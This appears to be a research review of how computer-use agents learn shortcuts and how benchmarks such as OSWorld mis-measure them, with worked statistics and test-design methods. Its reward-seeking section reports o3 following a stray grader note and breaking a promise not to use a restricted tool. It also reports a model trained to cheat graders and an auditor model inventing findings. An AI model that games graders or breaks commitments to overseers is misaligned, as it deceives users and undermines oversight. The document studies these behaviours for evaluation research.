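The CoinRun result suggests that 20 programs in which the brightest button is the wrong one might do more to remove the shortcut than another thousand in which it is the right one. But with Group Relative Policy Optimization, the agent learns nothing from one of those 20 programs if it clicks the brightest button in all eight attempts. If it reads the labels in 5% of attempts, it has a 34% chance of doing so at least once in eight (1 − 0.95⁸). If it reads them in one attempt in 1,000, the chance is 0.8%. Imitation avoids this problem because a demonstration supplies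 the correct click even if the agent would never have tried it.

The shortcut's failures in the exceptions also have to outweigh any advantage it has in ordinary programs. Suppose an agent that reads labels misreads some and succeeds 95% of the time in every program. An agent that clicks the brightest button succeeds every time in the 980 ordinary programs and fails every time in the 20 exceptions, so its success rate averaged across all 1,000 programs is higher, at 98%.

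| Policy | 980 ordinary programs | 20 exceptions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click the brightest button | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| Read the labels | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Training for average performance favours the shortcut here, unless exceptions make up more than 5% of the programs, in which case it favours reading. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that aims for the coin loses little or nothing in the ordinary levels, which may be why exceptions in 2% of levels had such a large effect.

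### The grader as a shared cue

A developer can recolour buttons and rearrange menus, but every reinforcement learning environment still needs a grader, the script or model that scores the result. An agent could therefore learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, regardless of what the user asked for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

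In one example, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Reward-seeking can work in every environment that has a grader, unlike exploiting an error in one simulator. When the grader rewards exactly what the user wants, a reward-seeking agent and one that follows the user's intention behave identically. They may differ when the grader is flawed or absent. For example, every training environment may include a script that checks for an exported file, but a user who just wants the file usually has no such script on their computer.

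### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for describing quantitatively which training pressures make a model's traits more common during reinforcement learning. A separate toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

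Evolutionary biology offers a simple way to see how training can select a trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which for a fixed set of prompts and possible answers becomes

Tₜ₊₁ − Tₜ = Cov(ωₜ, s).

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, Tₜ is the average level of the trait at step t, and ωₜ is the factor by which training changes the answer's probability. The average of ωₜ is 1. If 10% of answers show a trait and training makes each of them 1.5 times as likely, the trait's share rises to 15%, and the covariance between ωₜ and s is 0.05. A trait can become more common without causing success if it accompanies success, as brightness accompanied the correct button.

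Some evidence from real training runs suggests that this kind of selection is predictable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that behaviours present after imitation could become much more or less common during reinforcement learning. The model's developers predicted these changes more accurately when they combined a behaviour's initial frequency with its advantage under the reward.

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget of 1,000 training updates, and each update adds 0.01 to the log-odds of a strategy that does better than the alternatives in that environment. The log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of attempts that use the strategy. If the updates are split equally among 100 programs, a trick that works in only one program gets ten updates, while a strategy that works in all of them, and carries over fully from one to the next, gets 1,000. If both start at one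 attempt in 1,000, the general strategy rises to 96% of attempts, while the trick rises to only 0.11% of attempts in its own program. If the developer had used only that program, the trick would also have had 1,000 updates.

The same calculation favours reading labels over memorizing where buttons are, which is the reason for varied training. It favours general strategies whether or not developers want them.

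*Physics of RL* sets out assumptions under which a model comes to rely on reward-seeking. It sorts attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on direct skills. Both kinds can eventually earn the maximum reward, and each improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. Learning in one environment partly transfers to others, and more so if they are similar. In simulations, reward-seeking became more likely as the number of environments grew, provided that it started with higher average skill and transferred at least as well as direct skills. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more variety was needed for it to become dominant.

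The model's result depends largely on those two conditions, and its author describes several of its other assumptions as unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task directly doesn't help an agent that also reasons about reward. One reader objected that the model leaves out the effort this reasoning takes. If an agent still needs all the usual skills to edit a spreadsheet, thinking about the grader as well may take extra effort without raising the score, and training would then do little to encourage it.

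### Evidence from o3

Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking directly. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that described false preferences as fact. For one copy, the documents stated that graders reward a feature f and that another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite. For the second copy, they reversed the two preferences. Both copies then worked on the same tasks. The researchers' summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as

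grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite,

with the other authority always preferring whatever the grader doesn't. In one test, f was a compact way of writing a repeated operation in code, and the alternative was an ordinary loop. If the first copy used the compact form 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. Using two opposed authorities helps to rule out the possibility that the documents simply made a coding style more prominent.

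Across versions of o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training, the grader gap tended to grow when averaged over 14 coding tests. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the developer, the gap changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task required. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke this promise in order to complete the task.

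| Stage of training | Told that graders reward completion | Told that graders reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The method was tested on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat its graders. That version's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results show that reward-seeking grew as o3's training continued, but they don't test the hypothesis about variety, because nobody compared the later versions with versions that had the same amount of training in fewer environments. The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

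The tests on o3 involved coding and honesty, and *Physics of RL* used only simulated equations. No published experiment seems to have measured reward-seeking in agents trained on simulated desktops. A developer could measure it by training two copies of an agent with the same amount of compute, one on 10 programs and the other on 100, and comparing their grader gaps. The feature f could be something harmless, such as saving with a keyboard shortcut instead of the menu. Even a gap of zero would not rule out motives close to reward-seeking, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some of these are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself.

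### Varied graders and tasks

Developers can also vary the graders, which can make some strategies fail. Suppose an agent can pass a lenient check by exporting a blank page, but would fail a strict check of the page's contents. Real work passes either check 80% of the time. If a share q of tasks has the strict check and the agent can't tell which ones, blank pages succeed on 1 − q of tasks. Real work therefore succeeds more often once q exceeds 20%.

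If the agent can tell the checks apart, perhaps from the wording of the task, it does best by exporting blank pages for the lenient check and doing real work for the strict one. When the two checks are equally common, it succeeds 90% of the time this way, compared with 80% if it always does real work. In that case, adding strict checks trains the agent to recognize them. So varied graders remove a strategy only if the strategy loses reward in some training environments and the agent can't predict which ones.

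That condition is hard to meet for reward-seeking itself. Højmark and colleagues point out that an agent that correctly anticipates its grader receives as much reward as one that follows the developer's intention, so training does not penalize it. Making every check strict would force both agents to do the actual task during training, but it would not determine what either does when there is no check.

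Varied tasks have helped against a narrower strategy. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. With the first two rewards they tried, it learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same target was harder to exploit, but keeping false alarms low also required including targets with nothing to find. Reporting a hidden problem is always safe if every target has one, just as running to the right in CoinRun is safe until the coin is moved. With harmless targets included, a false alarm lost reward.

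### Training for the worst group

When a developer knows which cue might mislead the agent, worst-group training can help even if exceptions are rare. The developer divides the training environments into groups and looks for the policy that achieves

max_π min_g J_g(π), where J_g(π) = E[J(π, ξ) | ξ in group g].

The objective is the average score in whichever group the policy handles worst. In the example with 980 ordinary programs and 20 exceptions, a policy that clicks the brightest button scores 0% in its worst group, and one that reads the labels scores 95%. This objective therefore favours reading the labels, although the overall average doesn't.

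A common way to approximate the objective is to give each group a weight and raise the weight of any group where the policy often fails. One version multiplies each weight by e raised to the group's failure rate, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the two groups start with equal weights and the agent always clicks the brightest button, one step changes the weights to 27% for the ordinary programs and 73% for the exceptions. However much weight the exceptions have, the agent still needs occasional successes or demonstrations in them.

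Roboticists have used the same criterion to choose between designs. *Reset Dependence Is Embodied* (2026) scores robot bodies by their lowest reward under three training procedures, which differ in how attempts are reset. When trained under a strict procedure, the five bodies that did best under the standard one earned only 49.0% as much reward as the five that did best under the strict one. This method selects among finished designs without changing how each policy is trained, but it also requires the developer to know the relevant conditions in advance.

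Worst-group training can be useless if the developer chooses the wrong groups. If the developer groups the thousand programs by theme, and the brightest button is the wrong one in 2% of the programs in each theme, clicking the brightest button scores 98% in every group. Reading the labels scores 95%, so clicking the brightest button does better on both the worst-group objective and the average. If the training set has no such exceptions, changing the groups or weights cannot add any.

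If a group has only 20 exceptions and a large weight, an agent may memorize those 20 programs, so the developer needs to keep some aside for testing. A group of impossible tasks is worse, because its score never improves and the method keeps shifting weight towards it. Worst-group training also depends on the grader, which supplies every J_g. If blank pages pass the check in every group, an agent that produces them gets a perfect worst-group score.

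## What a score on one fixed desktop shows

OSWorld restores the same snapshot before every attempt at a task, so a sequence of clicks that worked once will usually work again. An agent that knew the right sequence could pass without looking at the screen. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues built such an agent in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) to see how well it would score.

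### A script that never sees the screen

They ran a leading model on each task and recorded its actions in a successful attempt. A script of about 1 MB then repeated the same clicks and keystrokes in order, without receiving any screenshots.

| Test | Model that supplied the recordings | Script |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | 45.7% | 6.9% |

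The recordings came from Claude Opus 4.6 for OSWorld and DigiWorld, and from Gemini 3 Pro for MobileWorld, a test of phone agents. OSWorld and MobileWorld have one fixed starting state for each task. DigiWorld, the researchers' own set of simulated phone apps, changes the stored data, theme and opening screen between attempts. The script succeeded on DigiWorld only at simple tasks such as logging out or opening the contacts list, where the button is always in the same place.

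The script scored half a point higher than the model on OSWorld, a difference of about two tasks, so the two did about equally well. A score of 71% on this test therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent can read a screen.

The script copied its actions from Claude Opus 4.6, so its success doesn't show whether the model was itself replaying memorized actions. On DigiWorld, where replay mostly fails, the model still completed 45.7% of tasks, so it can work from what is on the screen. The difference between its scores on OSWorld and DigiWorld doesn't measure memorization, because the two tests have different tasks on different kinds of device.

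Using recordings can help an agent. *DeltaReplay* (2026) describes a phone agent that reuses steps from earlier tasks and adapts them to the current one. Its success rate on AndroidWorld was 8 to 10 points higher than that of the same model without this memory. In one of the study's comparisons, plain replay scored 9.1 and the ordinary agent 63.6.

### Why the script's expected score equals pass@k

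D'Oro and colleagues prove that this result follows from the design of the test. Let pᵢ be the probability that the source model succeeds on task i, and suppose the researchers record k independent attempts at each task. On a deterministic test, the same actions from the same starting state always have the same result. The script therefore passes task i whenever at least one of the k attempts succeeded, which has probability

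1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.

If a model solves task i with probability pᵢ, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. The model's pass@k is the average of this chance over all tasks. It can't be lower than the model's average success rate, because (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ is never larger than 1 − pᵢ.

Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 20% of the time on the other half, so its average is 55%. With three recorded attempts per task, the script passes 99.9% of the first half and 48.8% of the second, or about 74% overall. With ten attempts, it passes about 95%. As long as the model has some chance of solving every task, more recordings will bring the script's score arbitrarily close to 100%, even though the model has not improved.

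D'Oro and colleagues conclude that pass@k is a poor measure for computer-use agents. Pass@k came from tests of code generation, where a program can produce several answers and discard the ones that fail. An agent's failed attempt may already have sent an email or deleted a file. This objection is strongest for work on a user's own computer. Pass@k is still informative when someone can restore the starting state and check each result, and it can show whether a model can ever do a task.

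### Variation between attempts

The proof assumes that only the model's choices vary, and in practice those vary a lot. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran GPT-5 ten times on OSWorld's tasks, using the Agent S3 software framework. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times. The outcome changed between attempts on about 42% of the tasks, although the task, model and desktop stayed the same.

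A benchmark's average hides most of this variation. Even if the agent had a 50% chance on each of those tasks, the overall score on 361 tasks would have a standard deviation of only 1.7 points across runs. The score can look stable even when a user who repeats one job gets different results.

Models normally choose their output partly at random, which is one source of variation. The researchers removed this randomness for three smaller models and ran each task three times.

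| Model | Average success, random | All three succeed, random | Average success, not random | All three succeed, not random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% | 22.2% | 29.3% | 16.6% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 12.5% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% | 15.2% | 29.0% | 20.5% |

Two models became more consistent and one became less consistent. If the model and the desktop were fully deterministic, every task would have the same outcome in all three runs, and the last two columns would match. They differ by 8 to 13 points, so something else must have changed between runs. For example, a window that opens slightly later gives the model a different screenshot, which may lead it to a different action. This kind of change affects the replay script only if it alters what a click does.

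Consistent results are not evidence of robustness, because the replay script would pass nearly the same OSWorld tasks every time, yet it fails almost completely when the theme or the stored data changes.

### Six apps in eight versions

*OpenApps* measures how much an agent's success changes between versions of the same software. Its six simple apps are a calendar, a messenger, a map, a to-do list, a shop and a code editor. The researchers ran seven agents more than 10,000 times on fifteen short tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to the to-do list. They used eight versions of the apps: the ordinary one, three with a different appearance, and four with different text, including a German translation. The table gives the average success of five agents over all fifteen tasks.

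| Agent | Ordinary version | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 78% (ordinary) | 84% (handwriting-style font) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75% | 69% (dark theme) | 82% (German) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41% | 5% (dark theme) | 43% (handwriting-style font) |
| Kimi-VL | 21% | 2% (German) | 29% (black and white) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 2% (German) | 23% (misleading descriptions) |

The study's best-known result is that Kimi-VL's success rate ranged from 63% to 4%, excluding tasks it never solved in any version. Over all fifteen tasks, the range is 29% to 2%, which is still a very large relative difference.

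The two strongest agents, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, varied much less on average, but part of their stability may come from the accessibility tree they received as well as a screenshot. A new font or colour doesn't alter the text in that tree. UI-TARS had only screenshots. In a smaller experiment with the ordinary version, GPT-4o succeeded every time with the tree and 11% of the time without it.

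Success on a single task can also change more than the average does. Claude forwarded a message correctly in 20% of attempts with the dark theme and 100% with long descriptions. GPT-4o's success on the same task ranged from 0% to 43%. These extremes are uncertain because there were only about 12 attempts for each combination of agent, task and version (10,000 runs across seven agents, fifteen tasks and eight versions). Choosing the task with the widest range also makes it more likely that chance exaggerated the difference.

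The researchers then compared how much outcomes varied within one version and across all of them. For UI-TARS, Kimi-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, the standard deviation across versions was more than twice that within a fixed version. For one task, the variance of a pass-or-fail result splits into two parts:

J̄(1 − J̄) = E[J(1 − J)] + Var(J),

where J is the success rate on one version and J̄ is its average over versions. The first term on the right is the variation between attempts, and the second is the variation between versions. The total can't be smaller than the first term, so the direction of the result was never in doubt. Its size is informative, however. If the standard deviation doubles, the variance quadruples, and differences between versions account for about three quarters of it.

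Even this may overstate the effect for weak agents. An agent that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has a 28% chance of failing all 12 attempts, which would make it look perfectly consistent within that version.

### Changes in behaviour

The versions also affected how the agents failed. Failed runs contained an average of 1.5 loops, in which the agent repeated the same action or sequence of actions, compared with 0.2 in successful runs. UI-TARS averaged about 2.2 loops per run with the dark theme and 1.2 in the ordinary version. It also opened an irrelevant app in 50% of runs with the dark theme, up from 5%.

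Invalid actions followed a different pattern. UI-TARS averaged 2.60 per run when the apps contained adversarial text, such as a banner stating that the task was complete, and 2.12 in the ordinary version. It averaged 0.71 with the dark theme, where it almost always failed. Its most common invalid actions included "finished" and "wait", which look like commands from the format it was trained on, so some of these errors may have occurred because the agent and the test software were poorly matched. The dark-theme average may be lower because an agent stuck in a loop has less occasion to announce that it has finished.

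The dark theme was not always a problem for UI-TARS. In a separate experiment, the researchers changed the screen resolution as well:

| Resolution | Ordinary theme | Dark theme |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 × 1080 | 69% | 6% |
| 1280 × 720 | 63% | 61% |
| 480 × 320 | 48% | 47% |

The dark theme made the agent nearly useless at the highest resolution but made almost no difference at the middle one, so a tester who used only the middle resolution would miss the problem.

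All of these agents date from 2025 or earlier, and current models are far more capable. The tasks also take only a few steps. In a longer task, an unfamiliar version could cause more mistakes, but the agent would also have more chances to notice them and recover. These results don't show which effect would be larger.

### Newer models on varied apps

D'Oro and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, three models from 2026, on DigiWorld. They compared configurations that differed in only one respect. On average, success rates changed by 9 to 21 points, depending on the model and on which feature differed. For Claude, the average change was 18.6 points for task details such as a recipient or an amount, 17.1 for stored data, 16.1 for the theme and 14.4 for the opening screen.

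Like flip rates, these figures count changes in both directions and include chance variation. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success with every theme. If a tester makes three attempts with each of two themes, the measured success rates will differ by an average of 31 percentage points. With 20 attempts each, the average difference will still be 12.5 points.

D'Oro and colleagues estimate that the true standard deviation between configurations of the same task is only about 5 points, and they attribute most of the observed spread to chance. The success rates they report don't settle whether this is right. About 68% of configurations had a success rate of 0%, and about 32% had a rate of 100%. If each configuration was attempted several times, the attempts nearly always agreed, so the differences between configurations were mostly real. But a configuration attempted only once can only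 score 0% or 100%, so if most were attempted once, the data can't separate real differences from chance.

The closest evidence on desktops is the test of cosmetic changes by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 2.7 points on average. They changed the icons, the time zone, the cursor size and the position of the dock (the strip of program icons at the edge of the screen) on two desktops, and also changed the wallpaper on one of them. Because they made these changes together, the results can't show which one mattered.

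OpenAI tested its first computer-use agent with the dock on the right of the screen instead of the left because this improved performance "slightly" (*CUA eval extra information*, 2025). OpenAI gives no figure, and the change was probably harmless. But a developer who tries several arrangements and reports the best result has measured the agent on a desktop that suits it, while users may keep their dock on the left.

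Wu and colleagues found that more disruptive changes cause larger losses in agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied nine everyday disturbances to OSWorld's tasks, including pop-ups, a different resolution and a lost network connection. UI-TARS-1.5-7B clicked on pop-ups that weren't covering anything it needed. When a simulated accidental click opened a menu, it focused on the menu instead of continuing with the task. Without a network connection, it kept repeating actions that could not work.

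Most such tests use artificial or temporary changes. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) points out that researchers have done little to test the lasting differences that build up as people use an app, such as their records and history. No one seems to have published results for the strongest models of late 2026 on controlled changes of appearance and content.

### What OSWorld's tasks require

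A score also depends on which skills the tasks need. The research group Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld's 361 usable tasks when the best models scored almost 70%. Most were realistic but simple, and the median task took six actions. About 15% needed only a terminal, where the user types commands instead of clicking. In another 30%, an agent could replace much of the clicking with terminal commands and short programs.

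An agent that uses a program to fill blank spreadsheet cells does useful work, and a new theme or toolbar is unlikely to affect it. But its success is little evidence that it could do the same job through the menus. Two agents with equal scores may therefore differ greatly in how sensitive they are to a new layout.

Epoch AI reported serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. One task was to zoom out a little, but the check accepted any reduction, even to an unreadable 10% zoom. Another called for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but the check also required noon on both days. If the checks on 10% of tasks rejected correct work, no agent could score above 90% by doing what users want. The true limit is probably higher, because some faulty checks are too lenient and the maintainers keep repairing the test.

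Those repairs make scores from different dates hard to compare. XLANG Lab changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and had changed about another 10% of the instructions by the time of the review. About 10% of tasks also depend on live websites, so they can become easier, harder or impossible without anyone editing the test.

Many instructions were ambiguous. One was "Make Times New Roman the default Font", which could mean the default for the open document or for all future documents. GPT-5 changed the open document and failed because the check was based on the program's general settings. Another task requires five addresses, but its check accepts only three.

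Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had a model rewrite the instructions to include details that the checks required. GPT-5's average success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, and the share of tasks it completed in all three runs from 45.4% to 57.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average rose less, from 70.2% to 73.1%. Some of the rewritten instructions resolved a real ambiguity, as a user could have done. Others described a quirk of the check that would be useless to know outside the test.

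### Familiarity with the test

An agent may know a test's quirks from training. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes how a test's public instructions and reference files can enter training data or influence how developers tune an agent. An agent with internet access could also find this material during the test. OSWorld's expected results are online, although Epoch AI knew of no case of an agent downloading them.

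Developers can also use the prompt to familiarise an agent with a test. For WebArena, OpenAI gave its agent tips about individual websites in the test. For example, it told the agent that a control on the shop's administration site looked like a drop-down menu but didn't work like one, and that when a task mentions the "main" branch of a code project, it often means "master". OpenAI's tips for OSWorld were more general, but they included the fact that the agent could declare a task infeasible. This helps because about 8% of OSWorld's tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent that declared every task infeasible would pass those.

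The clearest measurements of familiarity come from programming. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) discusses MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from an existing test and updates the checks to match. Success fell by 13.3 and 15.8 points on the modified tasks. This suggests that the original scores partly reflected familiarity with the original tasks, though some changes may have made the tasks harder. The paper therefore also looks for more direct evidence by checking whether models mention hidden grading rules that aren't in their instructions.

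### Separating the three

A score from one run on one fixed desktop mixes the effects of variation between attempts, variation between environments and the agent's familiarity with the test. Testers need a different comparison to measure each effect.

Repeated runs from the same snapshot measure variation between attempts. To measure variation between environments, the tester has to run the same task several times on each of several desktops and then subtract what chance would produce. Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a task on each of many desktops. Its average success rate is 50%, and the measured rates have a standard deviation of 25 points across desktops. If v is the true variance between desktops, then

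0.25² = v + (0.25 − v)/5.

This gives v = 0.0156, or a true standard deviation of 12.5 points. With only one attempt per desktop, the same calculation is impossible.

The effect of familiarity is harder to isolate. Changing the desktop makes remembered click positions useless, but it doesn't remove knowledge of the tasks and their checks. *ENVS* (2026) introduces OSWorld-Noisy, a version of OSWorld with 153 kinds of interruption. Both OSWorld-Noisy and *AgentHijack* keep OSWorld's tasks, so an agent that already knows what those tasks require keeps that advantage. A lower score on a new desktop could mean that the agent had memorized the old one or that the new one is harder to use.

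Testing a model that can't have seen the test can help separate the effect of familiarity with the published tasks from a difference in difficulty. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model trained before the test's release scores 60% on the published tasks and 55% on new tasks of the same kind, while a model trained afterwards scores 80% and 65%. The new tasks seem to be about 5 points harder, so familiarity might explain the other 10 points of the second model's drop. The comparison works best when the two models have similar ability, because a slight increase in difficulty may affect a weak model and a strong one very differently.

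## Choosing test conditions that cover the variation

Running an agent several times on each of several desktops shows how much its success depends on the desktop, but the result applies only to desktops like those in the test. A tester should therefore decide before the first run which desktops the result needs to cover. For example, "completes common word-processing tasks on Windows laptops with English or German settings" describes a population that a tester can sample, while "works on office computers" is too vague.

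The overall score has to reflect how common each condition is in real use. If only a fifth of users choose a dark theme, testing light and dark themes equally often is still sensible because it gives a more precise figure for dark themes. The tester can then give the dark-theme results a fifth of the weight in the overall score.

### Listing the axes

The axes that developers vary in training, such as theme, layout, stored content and response time, are also a good starting point for a test. The tester then chooses a few values for each axis. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that this requires dividing continuous settings into a finite set of values. Testers who do this are assuming that an agent behaves the same way throughout each range, which can be wrong. Delays of one and two seconds may both count as "short",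 but an agent that always waits a second and a half will fail only with the two-second delay.

A robotics study shows why a test needs to vary many conditions. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten robot policies that worked from camera images and written instructions, changing one of seven conditions at a time in simulated tasks. The table gives success rates for three of them.

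| Condition changed | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA | π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 4.3% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 50.3% | 6.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 71.8% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 59.1% | 79.6% |
| Background | 92.4% | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| Sensor noise | 76.7% | 25.3% | 79.4% |
| Arrangement of objects | 77.1% | 34.3% | 70.4% |

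The three policies scored within 3 points of each other under the original conditions. All three would have scored above 78% in a test that varied only the background, but two would have looked nearly useless in a test that varied only the camera.

Success can also drop only slightly because a policy ignores the input that was changed. OpenVLA-OFT coped fairly well with reworded instructions because it was largely ignoring them. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction, its success rate hardly changed on one of the four groups of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the policies often carried out the original task.

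A desktop test should include both changes that call for a different action and changes that don't. If the tester rewords "save the file", the agent should still save. But if the tester replaces the instruction with "discard the changes" on the same screen, an agent that always clicks "Save" will fail.

### Interruptions during a task

Some conditions, such as pop-ups and crashes, arise only after the agent has started. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 152 tasks in popular Android apps with five types of interruption: low-resource warnings, network problems, app failures, permission requests, and prompts such as update notices. The system triggers an interruption when certain words appear on the screen, so a map app asks for the user's location at a plausible moment. If the agent refuses the request, the app closes, and if it accepts, the settings screen opens.

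They measure robustness by taking the tasks that an agent completes without interruptions and calculating the share that it also completes with them:

robust success rate = (tasks completed both with and without interruptions) / (tasks completed without them).

| Model | Without interruptions | With interruptions | Robust success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3% | 68.4% | 73.8% |
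| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 60.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1% | 46.1% | 53.3% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 59.9% | 27.0% | 39.6% |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did equally well without interruptions but differed by 14 points with them.

But the robust success rate probably overstates how much interruptions reduce performance. Gemini completed 122 tasks without interruptions and 90 of the same tasks with them, an apparent loss of 32. It also completed 14 tasks with interruptions that it had failed without them. Interruptions seldom make a task easier, so most of those 14 gains probably reflect variation between attempts, and some of the 32 losses must too. Like a flip rate, this measure needs a baseline from repeated runs under identical conditions.

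The kind of interruption also matters. Agents usually dismissed a pop-up if they could. When Chen and colleagues left only the harder option, such as "Install Now", the robust success rate fell from 96% to 41% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 82% to 9% for AgentCPM-GUI-8B. When a shopping app crashed after GPT-4o had typed a search term, the model reopened the app and pressed the search button without retyping the term. These models are much weaker than current ones, but a test with only dismissible pop-ups would miss such failures in any model.

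### Holding out applications, generators and axes

What a good result shows also depends on what the agent practised in training. The tester can hold out conditions at several levels:

| Held out of training | What success in the test supports |
|---|---|
| Some combinations of familiar settings | The agent can combine settings it has practised separately |
| Some values, such as one theme | It can handle a new value on a familiar axis |
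| Whole applications | It can use new programs from the same source |
| All programs from one generator or toolkit | It does not depend on that source's conventions |
| A whole axis, such as response time | It can handle a kind of variation it never practised |

A held-out value should differ clearly from the training values. DeskForge's new theme was too similar, because it was modelled on macOS, like three of the training themes. If the developer won't disclose what the agent trained on, the tester can use programs written after the model's training ended.

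The number of held-out applications limits which failures a test can find. If an agent fails badly in 10% of applications, a random sample of 15 has a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) of missing all of those applications. Testing the same 15 with more themes would not lower that chance, but sampling 29 applications would bring it below 5%.

### Covering combinations

A tester with ten themes, ten layouts and ten sets of stored data can build 1,000 different desktops. There are 300 pairs of values from different axes, 100 for each pair of axes, and each desktop contains three of them, so covering every pair takes at least 100 desktops. The tester can reach this minimum by numbering the values on each axis from 0 to 9, combining every theme i with every layout j, and using data set (i + j) mod 10, which is the last digit of the sum. For example, theme 3 with layout 9 gets data set 2.

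These 100 desktops contain every pair but only a tenth of the triples. If the tester numbers the values at random, a failure that needs one particular theme, layout and data set has a one in ten chance of appearing. A set of 100 desktops drawn independently at random would have almost the same chance of including any given triple (9.5%), but only a 63% chance of including any given pair.

A set of tests that contains every combination of values for any t factors is called a *covering array* of strength t. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, give an example that covers all three-way combinations of ten two-valued settings with 13 tests instead of 1,024. For n factors with v values each, the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to

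vᵗ log n.

Adding axes therefore requires few extra tests, while adding values to each axis or covering larger combinations requires many more. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) considers 20 axes with ten values each, which have 10²⁰ combinations. One tool covered every pair of values with 180 tests, but covering every group of four may take about 20,000. A tester who can run only a limited number of tests would usually do better with many axes of three or four values each than with a few axes of ten.

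### How many factors a failure involves

Research on past faults suggests that testing small combinations of factors is usually enough for ordinary software. The table gives the cumulative percentage of failures that a given number of factors could trigger, based on data collected by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei.

| Factors | Medical devices | Web browser | NASA database | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
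| 1 | 66% | 29% | 68% | 17% |
| Up to 2 | 97% | 76% | 93% | 62% |
| Up to 3 | 99% | 95% | 98% | 87% |
| Up to 4 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 98% |

No failure in these studies depended on more than six factors. The US standards agency NIST calls this the interaction rule on its page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, and recommends covering all four-way to six-way combinations for strong assurance. The evidence has gaps, since only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls contained enough detail to count the factors. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) notes that testers usually combine covering arrays with random sampling because some faults may involve more factors than the array covers.

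A plausible reason for the pattern in ordinary programs is that faults often lie in branches of code that run only under certain conditions, and most of those conditions are simple. In aircraft software that Kuhn, Kacker and Lei examined, 74% of branching expressions contained one variable and 94% contained at most two. A neural network's behaviour does not come from explicit branches, so the pattern may not hold for it.

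Several small effects can also add up to a large one. Suppose each of ten unfamiliar settings independently reduces an agent's success rate by 5%. Changing one setting barely matters, but changing all ten leaves the agent with about 60% of its original success rate (0.95¹⁰). Searching for harmful pairs of settings would miss this problem, because no two settings interact.

Fei and colleagues define a measure that separates such accumulation from true interaction. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither of two changes, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one, and s₁₁ the rate with both. Their measure is zero when

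s₁₁ × s₀₀ = s₁₀ × s₀₁.

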